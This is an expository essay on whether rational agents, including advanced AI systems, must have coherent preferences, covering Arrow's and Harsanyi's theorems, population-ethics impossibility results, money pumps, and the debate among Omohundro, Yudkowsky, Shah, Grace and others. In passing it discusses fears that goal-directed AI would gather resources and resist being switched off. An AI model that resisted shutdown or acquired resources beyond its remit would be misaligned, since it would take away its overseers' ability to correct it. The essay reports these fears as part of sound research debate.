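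Researchers disagree about whether the brain has a common unit of value. Walasek and Brown (2023) argue that it does not, and that people can compare options only relative to particular goals or needs. On their view, Arrow's theorem does severely limit how rational one person's choices can be. If they are right, many people cannot avoid the theorem's limits by using strengths of preference, although designers could still give an artificial agent a common scale.

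### Harsanyi's weighted sum

With a common scale, the standard way to combine several utilities is to give each a weight and add them up. The economist John Harsanyi showed in 1955 that under fairly mild conditions there is no other way. Translated to one mind, the theorem assumes that the agent's preferences among lotteries satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, both on each standard taken separately and overall. It also assumes that the agent is indifferent between any two lotteries that are equally good on every standard. Then the agent's overall utility must be

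U = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + w₃u₃ + a constant,

where u₁, u₂ and u₃ are the utilities on the three standards and the w's are fixed weights. The reason is that U can depend only on the three utilities, and all four quantities are averages over the outcomes of a lottery, which forces the dependence to be linear.

Suppose a student scores the partners on each standard, giving the best 1 and the worst 0. The student scores the middle one by asking which lottery between the best and the worst would be equally good.

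| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 1 | 0.7 | 0 |
| Looks | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Wealth | 0.6 | 0 | 1 |
| Total with equal weights | 1.6 | 1.7 | 1.5 |
| Total if intelligence counts double | 2.6 | 2.4 | 1.5 |
| Total if wealth counts double | 2.2 | 1.7 | 2.5 |

Any weights she picks remove the cycle and give her a coherent ranking, and the arithmetic takes a minute. But equal weights favor B, doubling the weight of intelligence favors A, and doubling the weight of wealth favors C. Harsanyi's theorem does not determine which weights are right. Brandl and Brandt (2017) point out in *Arrovian Aggregation of Convex Preferences* that the theorem applies to one set of preferences in isolation, so the weights could even change when the preferences do.

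Putting every standard on a scale from 0 to 1 makes the weights depend on which options are available, so it is not a neutral way to settle them. Suppose that wealth counts double, so that the student ranks C first, A second and B third. She then meets D, who is middling in intelligence and looks but so rich that C is only halfway up the new scale of wealth. C's score for wealth falls from 1 to 0.5 and A's from 0.6 to 0.3. The totals become 1.6 for A, 1.7 for B and 1.5 for C. Adding D has reversed the order of the other three, which is the kind of effect that independence was supposed to prevent.

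A commenter on *A Difficulty in the Concept of CEV* (2013), a forum post about combining people's values, thought Harsanyi's theorem was more relevant to that problem than Arrow's. This seems right for a single agent too, if it can compare strengths of preference. The agent can then easily reach infinitely many coherent rankings, and its problem is that it has no agreed reason to choose one.

*The Specification Trap* (2025) draws a more pessimistic conclusion from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin's view that values such as liberty and equality have no common measure. If Berlin is right, any weights on these values are arbitrary, and no consistent utility function can represent human values completely. But people can still choose arbitrarily, as they do when they take one job over another. Berlin's view also does not imply that anyone's preferences are cyclic. Someone who finds liberty and equality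 incomparable may leave some pairs of options unranked, which makes her preferences incomplete but not necessarily inconsistent.

### Principles that no ranking satisfies

Adjusting the weights cannot help an agent whose principles already contradict each other. The best-known examples come from population ethics, the part of moral philosophy about how many people there should be and how well off they should be. Following Derek Parfit's 1984 work, the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius proved theorems showing that plausible principles about populations cannot all be true. One of them, from 2000, shows that any complete ranking of populations has at least one of six unattractive consequences. One of these consequences is Parfit's "Repugnant Conclusion", that for any population of very happy people there is a better one with far more people, whose lives are barely worth living.

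Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, applied these results to the objectives of AI systems. He thought Arrhenius's theorems mattered for AI but Arrow's might not, because Arrow's depends on restrictions that designers need not accept. The simplest of Arrhenius's theorems that he discusses has four principles, each of which applies when other things are equal.

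- Quality: there is some population, with everyone equally and very well off, that is at least as good as any population of people whose lives are barely worth living.
- Dominance addition: making everyone better off and also adding people with lives worth living does not make a population worse.
- Inequality aversion: if a group of people is well off, there is some larger group of badly off people such that it would be at least as good for everyone in both groups to be equally well off, at a level only slightly above that of the badly off.
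- Egalitarian dominance: if two populations are the same size, the first is perfectly equal, and everyone in it is better off than everyone in the second, then the first is better.

To see the conflict, let 100 represent a wonderful life and anything from 1 to 3 a life barely worth living. The sizes below are illustrative, since the principles require only that suitable sizes exist.

| Population | Who is in it |
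|---|---|
| P | 1 million people at 100 |
| Q | 1 million people at 101 and 99 million at 1 |
| R | 100 million people at 2 |
| S | 100 million people at 3 |

1. Start with P. Raise everyone in it from 100 to 101 and add 99 million people at 1, and you have Q. By dominance addition, Q is at least as good as P.
2. Share out the welfare in Q equally and you have R. The total is the same, 200 million. By inequality aversion, R is at least as good as Q.
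3. S has as many people as R, and all of them are better off. By egalitarian dominance, S is better than R.
4. Everyone in S has a life barely worth living. By quality, P is at least as good as S.

So P ≽ S ≻ R ≽ Q ≽ P. Although only one of these comparisons is strict, no utility function can represent them all, because it would have to give P a higher number than itself.

An agent that accepts all four principles is in the same position as the coffee drinker with two rules about sugar. Its four verdicts about these four populations already conflict, whereas the conflict in Arrow's theorem depends on how the agent would judge other possible sets of rankings. An AI told to maximize some weighted mixture of total welfare, average welfare and the avoidance of suffering would still have to rank P, Q, R and S, and every ranking of them breaks at least one of the principles. Eckersley adds that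 learning an objective from people's judgments does not avoid the problem. If the people who supervise the AI share these intuitions, their answers will contain the cycle, and an AI that turns those answers into a single score per outcome has to contradict some of them.

*On Controllability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2020) argues that people cannot fully control advanced AI, and quotes in support Arrhenius's conclusion that our considered moral beliefs are mutually inconsistent. The theorem supports this conclusion for anyone who holds all the principles, but it does not show that they must keep holding them all. Michael Huemer, for example, defended the Repugnant Conclusion in 2008, and someone who agrees with him can reject the quality principle and keep the other three. Giving up a principle is hard because each one seems more obviously true than any reason for rejecting it. Nothing in the proof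 makes the change difficult to compute.

Eckersley thought it would be irresponsible to build an AI that rejected one of the principles, given how little people agree about which is wrong. He preferred to let the AI leave some comparisons undecided, but it has to leave at least two undecided. If it leaves only P against S undecided, the other three principles still imply that S is better than R, R is at least as good as Q, and Q is at least as good as P, so by transitivity S is better than P after all.

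Alternatively, the AI can assign probabilities to the possible rankings. Every ranking breaks at least one of the four principles, so the principles' probabilities of being broken add up to at least 1, and at least one principle has at least a 1/4 chance of being broken. An AI could reach that minimum by splitting its confidence equally among four rankings that each break a different principle. If it has to choose between P and S, Eckersley would have it take the option more likely to be better if the margin is large enough and otherwise ask a human supervisor, who may well accept all four principles too.

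## From a standard of rationality to a forecast about AI, 2007 to 2024

Eckersley's AI asks a human supervisor for help when its principles conflict, but other writers have expected AI systems to remove such conflicts by themselves. The idea goes back to Steve Omohundro, whose company, Self-Aware Systems, was trying to build AI that could understand and change its own behavior. In a talk titled *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence*, Omohundro (2007) predicted that any AI able to improve itself would end up maximizing expected utility, whatever its initial design.

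Von Neumann, Savage and others had begun with axioms that they thought a rational agent must accept. Omohundro saw that this was a weak basis for a prediction, since a machine that developed in some complicated way need not obey anyone's axioms. He thought it more convincing to say that a machine is worse off for breaking them, so he recast violations of the axioms as "vulnerabilities", meaning ways for an agent to use up time, energy or other resources with no benefit from its own point of view.

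His example is someone with cyclic preferences among San Francisco, Palo Alto and Berkeley, who drives in a circle and wastes fuel even though nobody is trying to exploit him.

Omohundro also described a bird that mistook its reflection in a car bumper for a rival and flew at it for hours, returning every day for a month. Evolution had not prepared the bird for bumpers, and in general it removes only the vulnerabilities that matter in situations animals actually meet. Omohundro argued that a self-improving machine would search for its vulnerabilities in advance and would have an incentive to remove each one it found. He therefore expected the rational agent of economics to describe AI better than it describes people.

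The bird is a poor example of inconsistent preferences, because its mistake was a false belief about the world. A bird with perfectly coherent preferences and the same belief would also have attacked the bumper. But the contrast with evolution is important because it explains why a machine might become more coherent than any animal has. The doubtful step is the inference that an agent has an incentive to change its preferences if their inconsistency causes it a loss. People later disputed whether such an agent has that incentive by its own standards.

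A year later, Omohundro (2008), in *The basic AI drives*, described the move toward utility functions as a "drive", a tendency that an advanced AI will have unless something counteracts it. A talk on the same subject, Self-Aware Systems' *The Basic AI Drives* (2009), gives the example of a machine that wants to play both chess and checkers, and so has to decide how much weight to give each. As with the student choosing a partner, this is a reason to settle on some weights, but not on any particular ones.

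Omohundro told his audience that a system with no vulnerabilities must behave like a rational economic agent. This is not quite true if a vulnerability has to involve a certain loss. Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, points out that nobody has found a money pump of that kind for continuity. An agent that violates continuity might pay a penny to avoid a 10% risk of some terrible outcome, and the same penny to avoid a risk of one in a million, or any smaller risk. That is odd, but the agent gets something for its penny each time. An AI that considered the suffering of infinitely many people infinitely bad might behave in this way. (The philosopher Elliott Thornley also disputes the money pump for completeness.)

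### Mistakes that people could predict

Eliezer Yudkowsky made a more careful forecast in *Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent*, an article for the website Arbital that Bales dates to 2015. In its version of Omohundro's example, a passenger takes three taxi rides at $50 each and ends up where she started, $150 poorer.

The article also shows how someone with preferences like those in Allais's example can lose money. Two ten-sided dice give a number from 00 to 99. Gamble A pays $1 million on 90 to 99, and gamble B pays $5 million on 91 to 99. A switch that selects the gamble is set to A. Someone who prefers B, as many people do, pays a penny to move the switch to B. The first die, which gives the tens digit, comes up 9. A is now a certain $1 million, while B is a 90% chance of $5 million. Like many people, she prefers the certain million, so she pays another penny to move the switch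 back. She has spent two cents to return to the gamble she started with. If the first die had come up anything but 9, she would have won nothing with either gamble and lost one cent.

Yudkowsky expected strong optimization to remove behavior like this. He used "optimization" to mean any process that makes a system better at getting results, such as training, natural selection, or the system's own efforts to improve. It is enough for the agent or its programmers to notice that it is giving up resources for nothing and to want it to stop, even if none of them care about the axioms.

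He did not expect perfect coherence, which would take too much computation. Suppose an AI considers a mathematical statement and thinks it is probably false. Then someone asks how likely it is that the statement and a certain lemma are both true. The AI had not thought of the lemma, which helps greatly in proving the statement, so it gives a higher probability than before. Its two answers conflict, since two claims cannot be more likely to be true together than either is alone, but the AI has not made a careless mistake.

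So Yudkowsky limited his forecast to large violations of coherence that people could predict. If a violation is simple enough for us to foresee, a more capable agent can easily find it too. If it is also harmful enough to be worth our notice, the agent or its makers will have reason to remove it.

Yudkowsky's forecast is about how AI will look to us. An agent could satisfy it and still have a great many inconsistent preferences, as long as they were hard for people to find or did little damage. Similarly, chess grandmasters make mistakes, even though an amateur usually cannot say in advance where they will go wrong.

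The Arbital article also lists some exceptions. A training process might produce a very capable system but fail to remove one kind of inconsistency. Developers might also get a powerful system by running fixed algorithms on a huge amount of hardware and preventing it from modifying itself. Yudkowsky thought building an incoherent agent on purpose might be possible, though difficult.

### A utility function for any behavior

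The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah objected that a forecast of coherent behavior excludes nothing. Shah (2018), in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, starts from a complete description of what some agent does after every possible history of the world. For each history h and action a, let

U(h, a) = 1 if the agent would take action a after history h, and 0 otherwise.

The agent gets 1 at every step, and no agent could do better, so it maximizes U. A simpler version assigns a utility of 1 to the history that actually happens and 0 to every other history.

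Mr. S. passes this test even when he makes his three trades in a circle, because they maximize a utility function that assigns 1 to that series of events and 0 to every other.

Gustafsson blocks this move with a rule about when two outcomes count as the same. A philosopher setting a standard of rationality can adopt such a rule, but someone predicting what an AI will do has to know what the AI will actually care about, and that may not be what philosophers think it is reasonable to care about.

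Shah's examples are a robot that twitches constantly and an agent that always chooses the action whose name starts with "A". Both maximize some utility function, and it is hard to see how anyone could exploit them. But neither is goal-directed in the ordinary sense, which roughly means acting consistently to bring about certain results. Many fears about advanced AI, such as that it will gather resources and resist being switched off, concern goal-directed systems. Shah concluded that these fears do not follow from coherence alone.

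He agreed that nobody would build the twitching robot, but that is a fact about the people who build AI, which the theorems don't cover. He also expected an AI with an explicit utility function to usually be goal-directed, because the function would have to be fairly simple.

One could try to defend the forecast by allowing utilities only for states of the world at a particular time, not for whole histories. The taxi passenger would then be incoherent, since she pays to leave a state and later pays to return to it. Ngo (2019), in *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept*, found two main problems with this. One is that it rules out some sensible goals. For example, an author may want at least one person to read her book every year for the next thousand years. The state of the world in any one year may not show whether she has succeeded, because the records of earlier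 readers could be lost or forged.

The other problem is that the passenger never returns to exactly the same state. She is slightly older, remembers the trip and may be sunburned. No theorem requires an agent to ignore such details, though people normally do. If someone refuses an ice cream and accepts the same offer a second later, we say he has changed his mind or is being inconsistent. Ngo thought it better to stop using formal coherence to predict behavior and to talk about goal-directedness instead, even though that is a vaguer notion. He later lost confidence in the details of his definitions but stood by the general argument.

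The author's goal seems to me a more serious problem than the sunburn. A forecaster can reasonably bet that an AI won't care about tiny differences between two arrivals in Berkeley, but many people, and perhaps many AIs, care how an outcome comes about.

### What goes on inside

Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts replied to Shah in March 2021 with *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (Grace 2021). She accepts that any behavior could be coherent, but argues that an agent's behavior should be judged against the preferences and beliefs it really has, because an observer can invent a utility function for an agent without showing that the agent has it.

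She imagines two parked cars with a couple in each. One couple is happy to sit there. In the second car, one partner wants to climb a mountain, the other wants to swim in the sea, and neither will give way. The cars look the same from outside, but the second is more likely to drive off eventually.

Grace also describes an assistant program that buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week. It then accepts a $7 upgrade that adds morning classes, and later a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 for a membership with no morning classes. The program may have wanted exactly this series of purchases. But if it really wants the user to have a good membership and plenty of money, and weighs these two aims differently in each comparison, it is wasting something it values. Grace thinks this gives it a reason to change.

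In a comment on Grace's post, Ngo objected that nobody knows what such inner preferences are. He compared expected utility to the "health points" of characters in computer games, who die when their points run out. Health points are related to health, and one could prove theorems about them, but they wouldn't help anyone design an artificial liver. Grace had tentatively described a preference as something that tends to produce actions favoring certain outcomes in many circumstances. Ngo thought this again defined preferences in terms of behavior, and Shah's objection applies to such definitions. Ngo's objection has some force, but we often explain people's behavior by conflicting desires without being able to define a desire precisely. Grace's argument requires only that some AI systems have conflicts of this sort.

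She also guessed that reform would usually produce an agent with similar aims that wastes less and looks more goal-directed. For example, an agent that inconsistently trades a red ball for anywhere from ten to fifteen blue balls is more likely to settle on a rate of about twelve than to acquire an unrelated desire. This is plausible when the conflict is over an exchange rate. It is less helpful with a cycle such as Mr. S.'s, because three different rankings are equally close to his current preferences.

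Shah replied that he had never denied this kind of argument. He was objecting to the idea that intelligence alone implies having goals, and he and Grace agreed that coherence arguments apply only to agents that already have goals to some degree. Such agents may come under pressure to pursue their goals more consistently. Neither claimed to know how strong that pressure is.

### Self-reform, design and competition

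Grace lists three ways this pressure could work. An agent might reform itself, the people or processes that produce agents might make them more coherent, or coherent agents might outcompete the rest.

AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), which Grace wrote after the exchange with Shah, lists several conditions an agent has to meet before it will reform itself. It has to detect the conflict among its preferences, which may be difficult if it has very many of them and cannot inspect them easily. It has to face a realistic chance of losing enough to make the problem a priority. It also has to be able to change its preferences and to see the loss as a reason to do so. Mr. S. could instead decide that since each trade was an improvement, the three together must have been worth three cents.

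Software may be much easier to modify than a human brain, so AIs could meet the condition about ability more often than people do. But an agent that wants to stop losing money can instead keep its preferences and adopt a rule, such as Thoma's, about which trades to refuse. Bales doubts that we should expect AI systems to modify themselves to avoid exploitation. Of Grace's three routes, self-reform seems the least reliable, because it needs all of these conditions to hold.

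Designers can correct an agent without its cooperation. If a company's assistant keeps buying worse gym memberships for more money, the company will probably retrain it. Automatic training can have the same effect. *Agency and Coherence*, a forum post, quotes Yudkowsky on a system that gives five apples for something it later trades for two oranges, then trades the oranges for four apples. Training that rewards the system for having more apples will discourage this, even if nobody has looked for inconsistencies.

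But training only corrects what happens during training. An AI could still waste everything it has in a situation that never came up there, like the bird with its bumper. Designers also want an AI to share their preferences, which is a different aim from coherence. Grace gives the example of an AI that values red balls at $15 on Tuesdays and less on other days. It may be coherent, but an owner who refuses to pay $13 for a red ball on any day will still want to change it. I expect pressure from designers and training to be the strongest of the three where results are easy to measure, but it could be almost absent elsewhere.

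*Agency and Coherence* describes a different process, competition among simple creatures that start with random reflexes for changing their surroundings. Creatures that never undo their own work reach useful situations more reliably and leave more descendants than those that keep turning one situation into another and back again. Once there are enough coherent creatures, they can also hunt for inconsistent ones and exploit them, which increases the pressure against inconsistency. Like the competition that Levine describes, this process can make coherence more common without any inconsistent creature becoming coherent.

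A coherent agent can also be too slow to win. A commenter on the post compares a coherent agent that takes one unit of time per step with a rival that takes 0.99 units but acts incoherently on 1% of its steps. If a single incoherent step loses the race, the rival still wins more often than not in any task of up to 68 steps. Its chance of taking 68 good steps in a row is 0.99 to the power of 68, or about 50.5%, and one more step brings it just below half. Which agent competition favors therefore depends on the length of the task.

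Competition through exploitation also requires exploiters, and Bales argues that they usually have easier ways to take advantage of someone than through incoherent preferences. Fraudsters lie, and investors profit from knowing more about the stock market than other people. A perfectly coherent AI could fall victim to both. An AI's developers might therefore do better to teach it about fraud and finance than to remove its last few preference cycles.

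Bales points to company boards as evidence that somewhat incoherent agents can survive competition. Even in markets where bad decisions lead to severe losses, many boards decide by majority vote, which can produce the cycles that Condorcet described. Presumably people rarely exploit the cycles, or majority voting has advantages that make up for the harm. This evidence is only suggestive, because a board is not a single mind. Grace mentions that individual people still make inconsistent choices in Allais's example, after hundreds of thousands of years of biological and cultural evolution.

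Bales rejects the original forecast but accepts a weaker one. The pressure on advanced AI should make it more like an agent that nobody can exploit than it would otherwise have been, especially in common situations and where exploitation is a serious risk. The weaker forecast seems about right. It allows for an AI that bargains flawlessly with customers but has cyclic preferences about things nobody ever offers it.

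### The agent that stays put

Wentworth and Lorell returned to Shah's objection with a small theorem that does not involve trades or exploiters. *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* (2024) describes a world with several possible states. At each step the agent chooses an action, which together with the current state determines the next state. The agent's choice may depend on the time and the state. Only the final state has any value.

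Suppose an agent can be in Berkeley, San Francisco or San Jose, and can travel from any of these cities to any other in one step for free. The agent always stays where it is. For which values of ending in each city, v(Berkeley), v(San Francisco) and v(San Jose), is staying put the best thing to do?

- If it starts in Berkeley, it ends in Berkeley, although it could have ended in either of the other cities. Staying is best only if v(Berkeley) is at least as high as the other two values.
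- If it starts in San Francisco, staying is best only if v(San Francisco) is at least as high as the other two.
- If it starts in San Jose, the same must be true of v(San Jose).

All three conditions hold only if the three values are equal, so staying put everywhere is optimal only for an agent that does not care where it ends up. The same is true of always traveling from Berkeley to San Francisco, from San Francisco to San Jose and from San Jose to Berkeley. The three starting points lead to three different final cities, even though the agent could have ended up in any of them each time.

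If the agent that stays put made one exception and left San Jose for Berkeley whenever it was there, it would be doing the best it could for an agent that valued Berkeley and San Francisco at 1 and San Jose at 0. It would then have a modest goal, which is not to end up in San Jose.

The general proof uses backward induction. The value of an earlier state is the best final value that the agent can reach from it. Suppose that, at a given time, the agent would choose state X over Y from one starting point and Y over X from another. If both choices are optimal, X and Y must be equally good, and so must the final states that the agent then reaches from them. If chains of such equalities connect all the final states, the agent's behavior is optimal only if it values them all equally. Otherwise, one can group the connected final states, order the groups by the agent's choices between them, and number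 the groups from worst to best. The agent's behavior is optimal when these numbers are used as the values of the final states.

The theorem answers the claim that maximizing utility rules out no behavior. Shah's utility function rewards each action as the agent takes it, but in the theorem those rewards are always zero. Wentworth and Lorell agree that any behavior is optimal for some choice of such rewards, but they argue that much less behavior is optimal for an agent that cares only about results far in the future. The result also holds roughly for roughly optimal agents. If the agent that stays put always comes within some small amount of the best final value available, no two cities can differ in value by more than that amount.

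But the theorem assumes that the agent cares only about the final state, and Shah had denied that this follows from coherence. It also leaves out the author in Ngo's example, who cares about every year along the way. A commenter on the post objected that assigning values to outcomes at the start assumes most of what a coherence theorem ought to prove. The reply was that an AI able to make and carry out long-term plans must behave roughly as if it were maximizing a utility function over distant parts of the world. That is reasonable to expect of an AI that makes such plans, but the theorem does not show that an intelligent system must make them.

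The theorem also assumes that there is no uncertainty. Wentworth and Lorell say their proof fails if the agent does not know which state it is in, as real agents often don't. To apply the theorem, we also have to know what the agent would do from every starting point. If we only see it stay in Berkeley, we can't distinguish it from an agent that loves Berkeley.

Even then, an agent that stays in whichever city it starts in may have nothing to fix. It may be indifferent among the cities, and its preferences are then already coherent, because a utility function can assign every outcome the same number. Or it may be unable to compare the cities and see no reason to move. It would behave the same way in both cases, and would never end up in a city that it likes less than another it could have reached.

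## Does an inconsistent agent have its own reason to reform? The question of 2021

In March 2021, Katja Grace argued that an agent has a reason to change if it wastes something it values, and that designers and competition may also push it to change. In June, she raised the possibility that every inconsistent agent is indifferent among all its options without knowing it. Such an agent would have nothing to fix. This doubt concerned only the agent's own reason to change, not the pressure from designers and competition.

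Mr. S. ends his three trades with the job he started with and three cents less, but he judged each trade an improvement. Grace asked why he should reform because of the loss and ignore the improvements.

### Apples and dollars

Suppose an agent is indifferent between an apple and $1, and also between an apple and $2, however much of either it already has. We can write each trade as a pair of numbers, the change in apples followed by the change in dollars. Selling an apple for $2 is (−1, +2), and buying one for $1 is (+1, −1). The agent doesn't mind making either trade. If it makes both, the result is

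(−1, +2) + (+1, −1) = (0, +1).

The agent has its apple back and an extra dollar, and at each step it considered itself exactly as well off as before. So gaining a dollar seems to make no difference to it. If it makes the trades in reverse, it loses a dollar, and that seems to make no difference either.

With a single exchange rate, the agent could move only along a line of combinations that it values equally. With two rates the lines cross, and the agent can reach any combination of apples and dollars by following one line and then the other. To get from four apples to two, for example, it sells all four at $1 each and buys two back at $2 each. In general, to change its apples by a and its dollars by d, it makes the trade (−1, +1) −2a − d times and the trade (−1, +2) a + d times, where a negative number means trading in the other direction.

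The inconsistency also affects other goods. If a loaf of bread is worth $2 to the agent, then it is worth one apple at one rate and two apples at the other. The same goes for anything else with a price in dollars. Grace compared this to logic, where a single contradiction implies every statement.

An agent that can place any value on anything can say that more coherent preferences would make it better off, but it can equally well say this of less coherent ones. Grace wanted to know why agents should become more coherent rather than less. She did not think real people were indifferent to everything, and she had the impression that they become more coherent over time. She was looking for an argument that would explain this and also apply to an AI with a very different mind.

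### The step that needs transitivity

Let S be the agent's starting position. After selling an apple for $2 it is in position T, and after buying the apple back for $1 it is in position S+, which is S with an extra dollar. The agent judges that S ~ T and T ~ S+. We can conclude that S ~ S+ only if we assume that its indifference is transitive, and this agent violates transitivity. It would presumably accept a free dollar, so S+ ≻ S. These three judgments conflict, and the agent has no obvious reason to trust the two indifferences over its preference for a free dollar.

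If the agent accepted every conclusion of this kind, it would be indifferent among all outcomes and therefore already coherent. If it does not accept them, it has no reason to regard reform and further decay as equally good.

The comparison with logic supports this. From P and not-P, one can derive any statement Q. Since P is true, "P or Q" is true, and since P is false, Q must be true. Yet someone who believes that a shop closes at five and, when asked in another way, that it closes at six doesn't conclude that Paris is in Peru. When he notices the contradiction, he tries to find out which belief is wrong. He can also accept both steps of the derivation, whereas the agent with the apples has already broken the rule that Grace's chain of trades relies on.

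Intransitive indifference can also have a harmless cause. Suppose an apple is worth $1.50 to an agent that cannot notice differences in value of 50 cents or less. The agent will be indifferent between an apple and $1 and between an apple and $2, although it prefers $2 to $1. In *The transitive core* (2018), the economist Hiroki Nishimura shows how to find the underlying ranking. The agent prefers $2.25 to an apple but is indifferent between $2.25 and $2, so $2 must be worth more to it than an apple. Nishimura proves that such comparisons reveal the agent's whole ranking if the options vary continuously and their values span more than twice the smallest difference it can notice.

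This agent has a good reason to reform, since it would be correcting its perception without giving up anything it values. But poor perception cannot explain every case. An agent that would sell a hundred apples at once for either $100 or $200 is not overlooking a small difference.

### Three steps ago

The AI safety researcher Steve Byrnes replied to Grace with an example of a cycle that people might really have. Someone has won a prize and can choose five lovely plates (A), five lovely plates and ten ugly ones (B), or five plates of ordinary quality (C). When offered two options at a time, she takes B over A because it has more plates, C over B because its plates are nicer on average, and A over C for the same reason. Byrnes thought such cycles were natural because nobody can keep an entire future situation in mind, and different comparisons draw attention to different features.

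Yaakov T, in *All of Yaakov T's Comments + Replies*, asked whether someone who cares about average quality wouldn't also prefer A to B, which would break the cycle. Byrnes answered that the lovely plates in A and B might be identical, so seeing A and B side by side could give her the idea of using the good plates and putting the ugly ones aside. That idea would be less likely to occur to her when she compares B with C.

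Nobody had tested this exact cycle, but there is good evidence for the effect behind it. Hsee (1998) found that people who saw only one set of dinnerware valued 24 intact pieces more highly than a set that contained the same 24, seven more intact pieces and a few broken ones. People who saw both sets preferred the larger one. *"Less Is Better" in Separate Evaluations Versus "More Is Better" in Joint Evaluations*, a 2023 replication, was mostly successful. Most people would probably think their judgment was better when they could see both sets, so in this case they have some idea which judgment to correct.

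Suppose the prizewinner starts with A and pays 25 cents for each swap, first to B, then to C, then back to A. Byrnes expected her to compare her position with the one three steps earlier, quickly notice that she has the same plates and 75 cents less, and stop.

That is surely what most people would do. But the comparison adds a fourth judgment to her original three, and she cannot work out from it which of those three to give up. Noticing the loss does not always prevent it, either. In the upfront money pump, Mr. S. can work out the entire series of offers before it begins, and he still pays.

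Byrnes also thought that people have a separate wish not to work against themselves. When two preferences interfere with each other, a person can satisfy both better by preventing the interference, so she gets into the habit of looking for such conflicts. Traders make a market more consistent in a similar way when they look for goods that sell at two different prices.

This works well for the agent with the apples. Suppose it wants more apples and more money. If it sells ten apples at $1 each and buys five back at $2 each, it loses five apples and gains no money. It would have avoided the loss by using any single rate for both trades. Its desire for apples gives it a reason to do that, even if it doesn't care about consistency.

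### What Mr. S. would have to give up

It is harder to find a change that serves every preference when the preferences form a cycle. Wherever Mr. S. stops trading, he goes against one of his three preferences. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith used to find money pumps persuasive, but came to doubt them after conversations, partly with himself, in which the agent with the cycle was unmoved.

Carlsmith denies that Mr. S. can become coherent without giving up something he cares about, because all three preferences are real, not slips. Mr. S. may care more about each of them than about a few cents. A preference for A over B is only about what to take when the choice is between A and B. It is unlike a small agent inside him that wants as much of something as possible, which could usually agree on a compromise with other such agents. Flipping a coin to decide which preference to drop may be fairer,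 but he still has to drop one.

Carlsmith also objects to saying that money pumps give Mr. S. an incentive to reform. We normally measure an agent's incentives by its utility function, but Mr. S. has none, and whether he should acquire one is the question at issue. This objection goes a little too far, since an agent can want three more cents without having a utility function. But Mr. S. has no way to weigh the three cents against his preference for A over B.

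A wish for consistency would give him a reason of his own, but he would have to weigh it against everything else he wants. Someone who finds the Repugnant Conclusion horrible may care more about avoiding it than about having transitive preferences. Some systems may have no wish for consistency. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Grace (2022) imagines a machine that tidies a house by following a huge number of fixed reflexes, such as moving north whenever it is in the hallway. The machine could tidy reliably without tending to become more coherent, unless some of its reflexes happened to act on its own thinking.

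Philosophers disagree similarly about beliefs. According to Daoust (2020), John Broome is convinced that people are required to have consistent beliefs but cannot find a satisfactory argument for this, while Niko Kolodny argues that there is no reason to be consistent and that what matters is believing what is true. Even on Kolodny's view, contradictory beliefs are worth investigating, because at least one of them must be false. Preferences have no agreed counterpart to truth, so an agent with cyclic preferences cannot appeal to the same reason for investigating them.

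Carlsmith thinks there are better arguments against cyclic preferences than the one about losing money. Suppose someone prefers apples to oranges, oranges to pears, pears to grapes and grapes to apples. She can choose between two coin flips, one that yields apples or pears and one that yields oranges or grapes. She should choose the first, because she prefers apples to oranges and pears to grapes. But she should also choose the second, because she prefers grapes to apples and oranges to pears.

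Here a single choice gets her into difficulty, without an exploiter or a series of trades. She can escape by rejecting the principle that one gamble is better than another if each of its equally likely prizes is better than a matching prize in the other. But the principle is hard to reject, because it is at least as obvious as most of people's preferences about fruit. So anyone who accepts it has a reason to remove the cycle, but still has to decide which preference to drop.

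### Keeping the damage in one place

In Grace's example, the inconsistency spreads because the agent will exchange money for anything. Grace wondered whether inconsistency might sometimes stay within one region of an agent's preferences, and a reply to her post suggested sacred values as an example. A person who would never sell a friendship can have very inconsistent prices for fruit without putting any price on her friends. She could even be willing to spend money on a friendship, as long as she never gives one up for money.

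An inconsistency can be fairly harmless even when it involves every preference an agent has. To adapt an example of Nishimura's, suppose someone compares ten wines, numbered 1 to 10. She prefers the higher-numbered wine in each pair, except that she prefers wine 1 to wine 10. Each of her 45 preferences is then part of a cycle. For instance, she prefers 3 to 2, 2 to 1, 1 to 10 and 10 to 3. If we linked these preferences in Grace's way, all ten wines would count as equally good.

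That would be a strange conclusion to draw from one odd preference out of 45. Nishimura instead proposes to keep a preference for X over Y only if anything at least as good as X is also at least as good as Y, and whenever Y is at least as good as something, X is too. This rule keeps all 28 preferences among wines 2 to 9 and drops the 17 that involve wine 1 or wine 10. In *The Rational Core of Preference Relations*, Cerreia-Vioglio and Ok (2018) do something similar for lotteries by looking for the largest part of a person's preferences that satisfies both transitivity and independence.

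The wine drinker can also make all her preferences consistent by reversing just one, her preference for wine 1 over wine 10. If she wants to change as little as possible, she knows to reverse that one.

### Six ways to rank three jobs

Mr. S. has no such obvious repair. Like the coffee drinker with her three cups, he has six rankings to choose from.

| New ranking | Preferences he would have to reverse |
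|---|---|
| A ≻ B ≻ C | C over A |
| B ≻ C ≻ A | A over B |
| C ≻ A ≻ B | B over C |
| A ≻ C ≻ B | B over C, C over A |
| B ≻ A ≻ C | A over B, C over A |
| C ≻ B ≻ A | A over B, B over C |

The first three rankings tie as the nearest repair, because each reverses only one preference. (With many more options, even finding a nearest repair can take a great deal of computation.)

No rule can break the tie using these preferences alone. If we rename A as B, B as C and C as A, the cycle stays the same, but A ≻ B ≻ C becomes B ≻ C ≻ A. A rule that picked either ranking would therefore depend on the names of the jobs. Nishimura's rule does not depend on names, and it leaves all three jobs unranked.

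Knowing how often a person makes each choice can break the tie. In *A Measure of Rationality and Welfare*, Apesteguia and Ballester use these frequencies to find the ranking that conflicts least with his choices. Suppose Mr. S. faces each pair of jobs 100 times. He picks A over B 95 times, B over C 90 times and C over A 60 times. The ranking A ≻ B ≻ C conflicts with 5 + 10 + 60 = 75 of his choices. C ≻ A ≻ B conflicts with 135, B ≻ C ≻ A with 145, and the other three rankings with even more. Apesteguia and Ballester prove that exact ties almost never occur when frequencies are taken into account.

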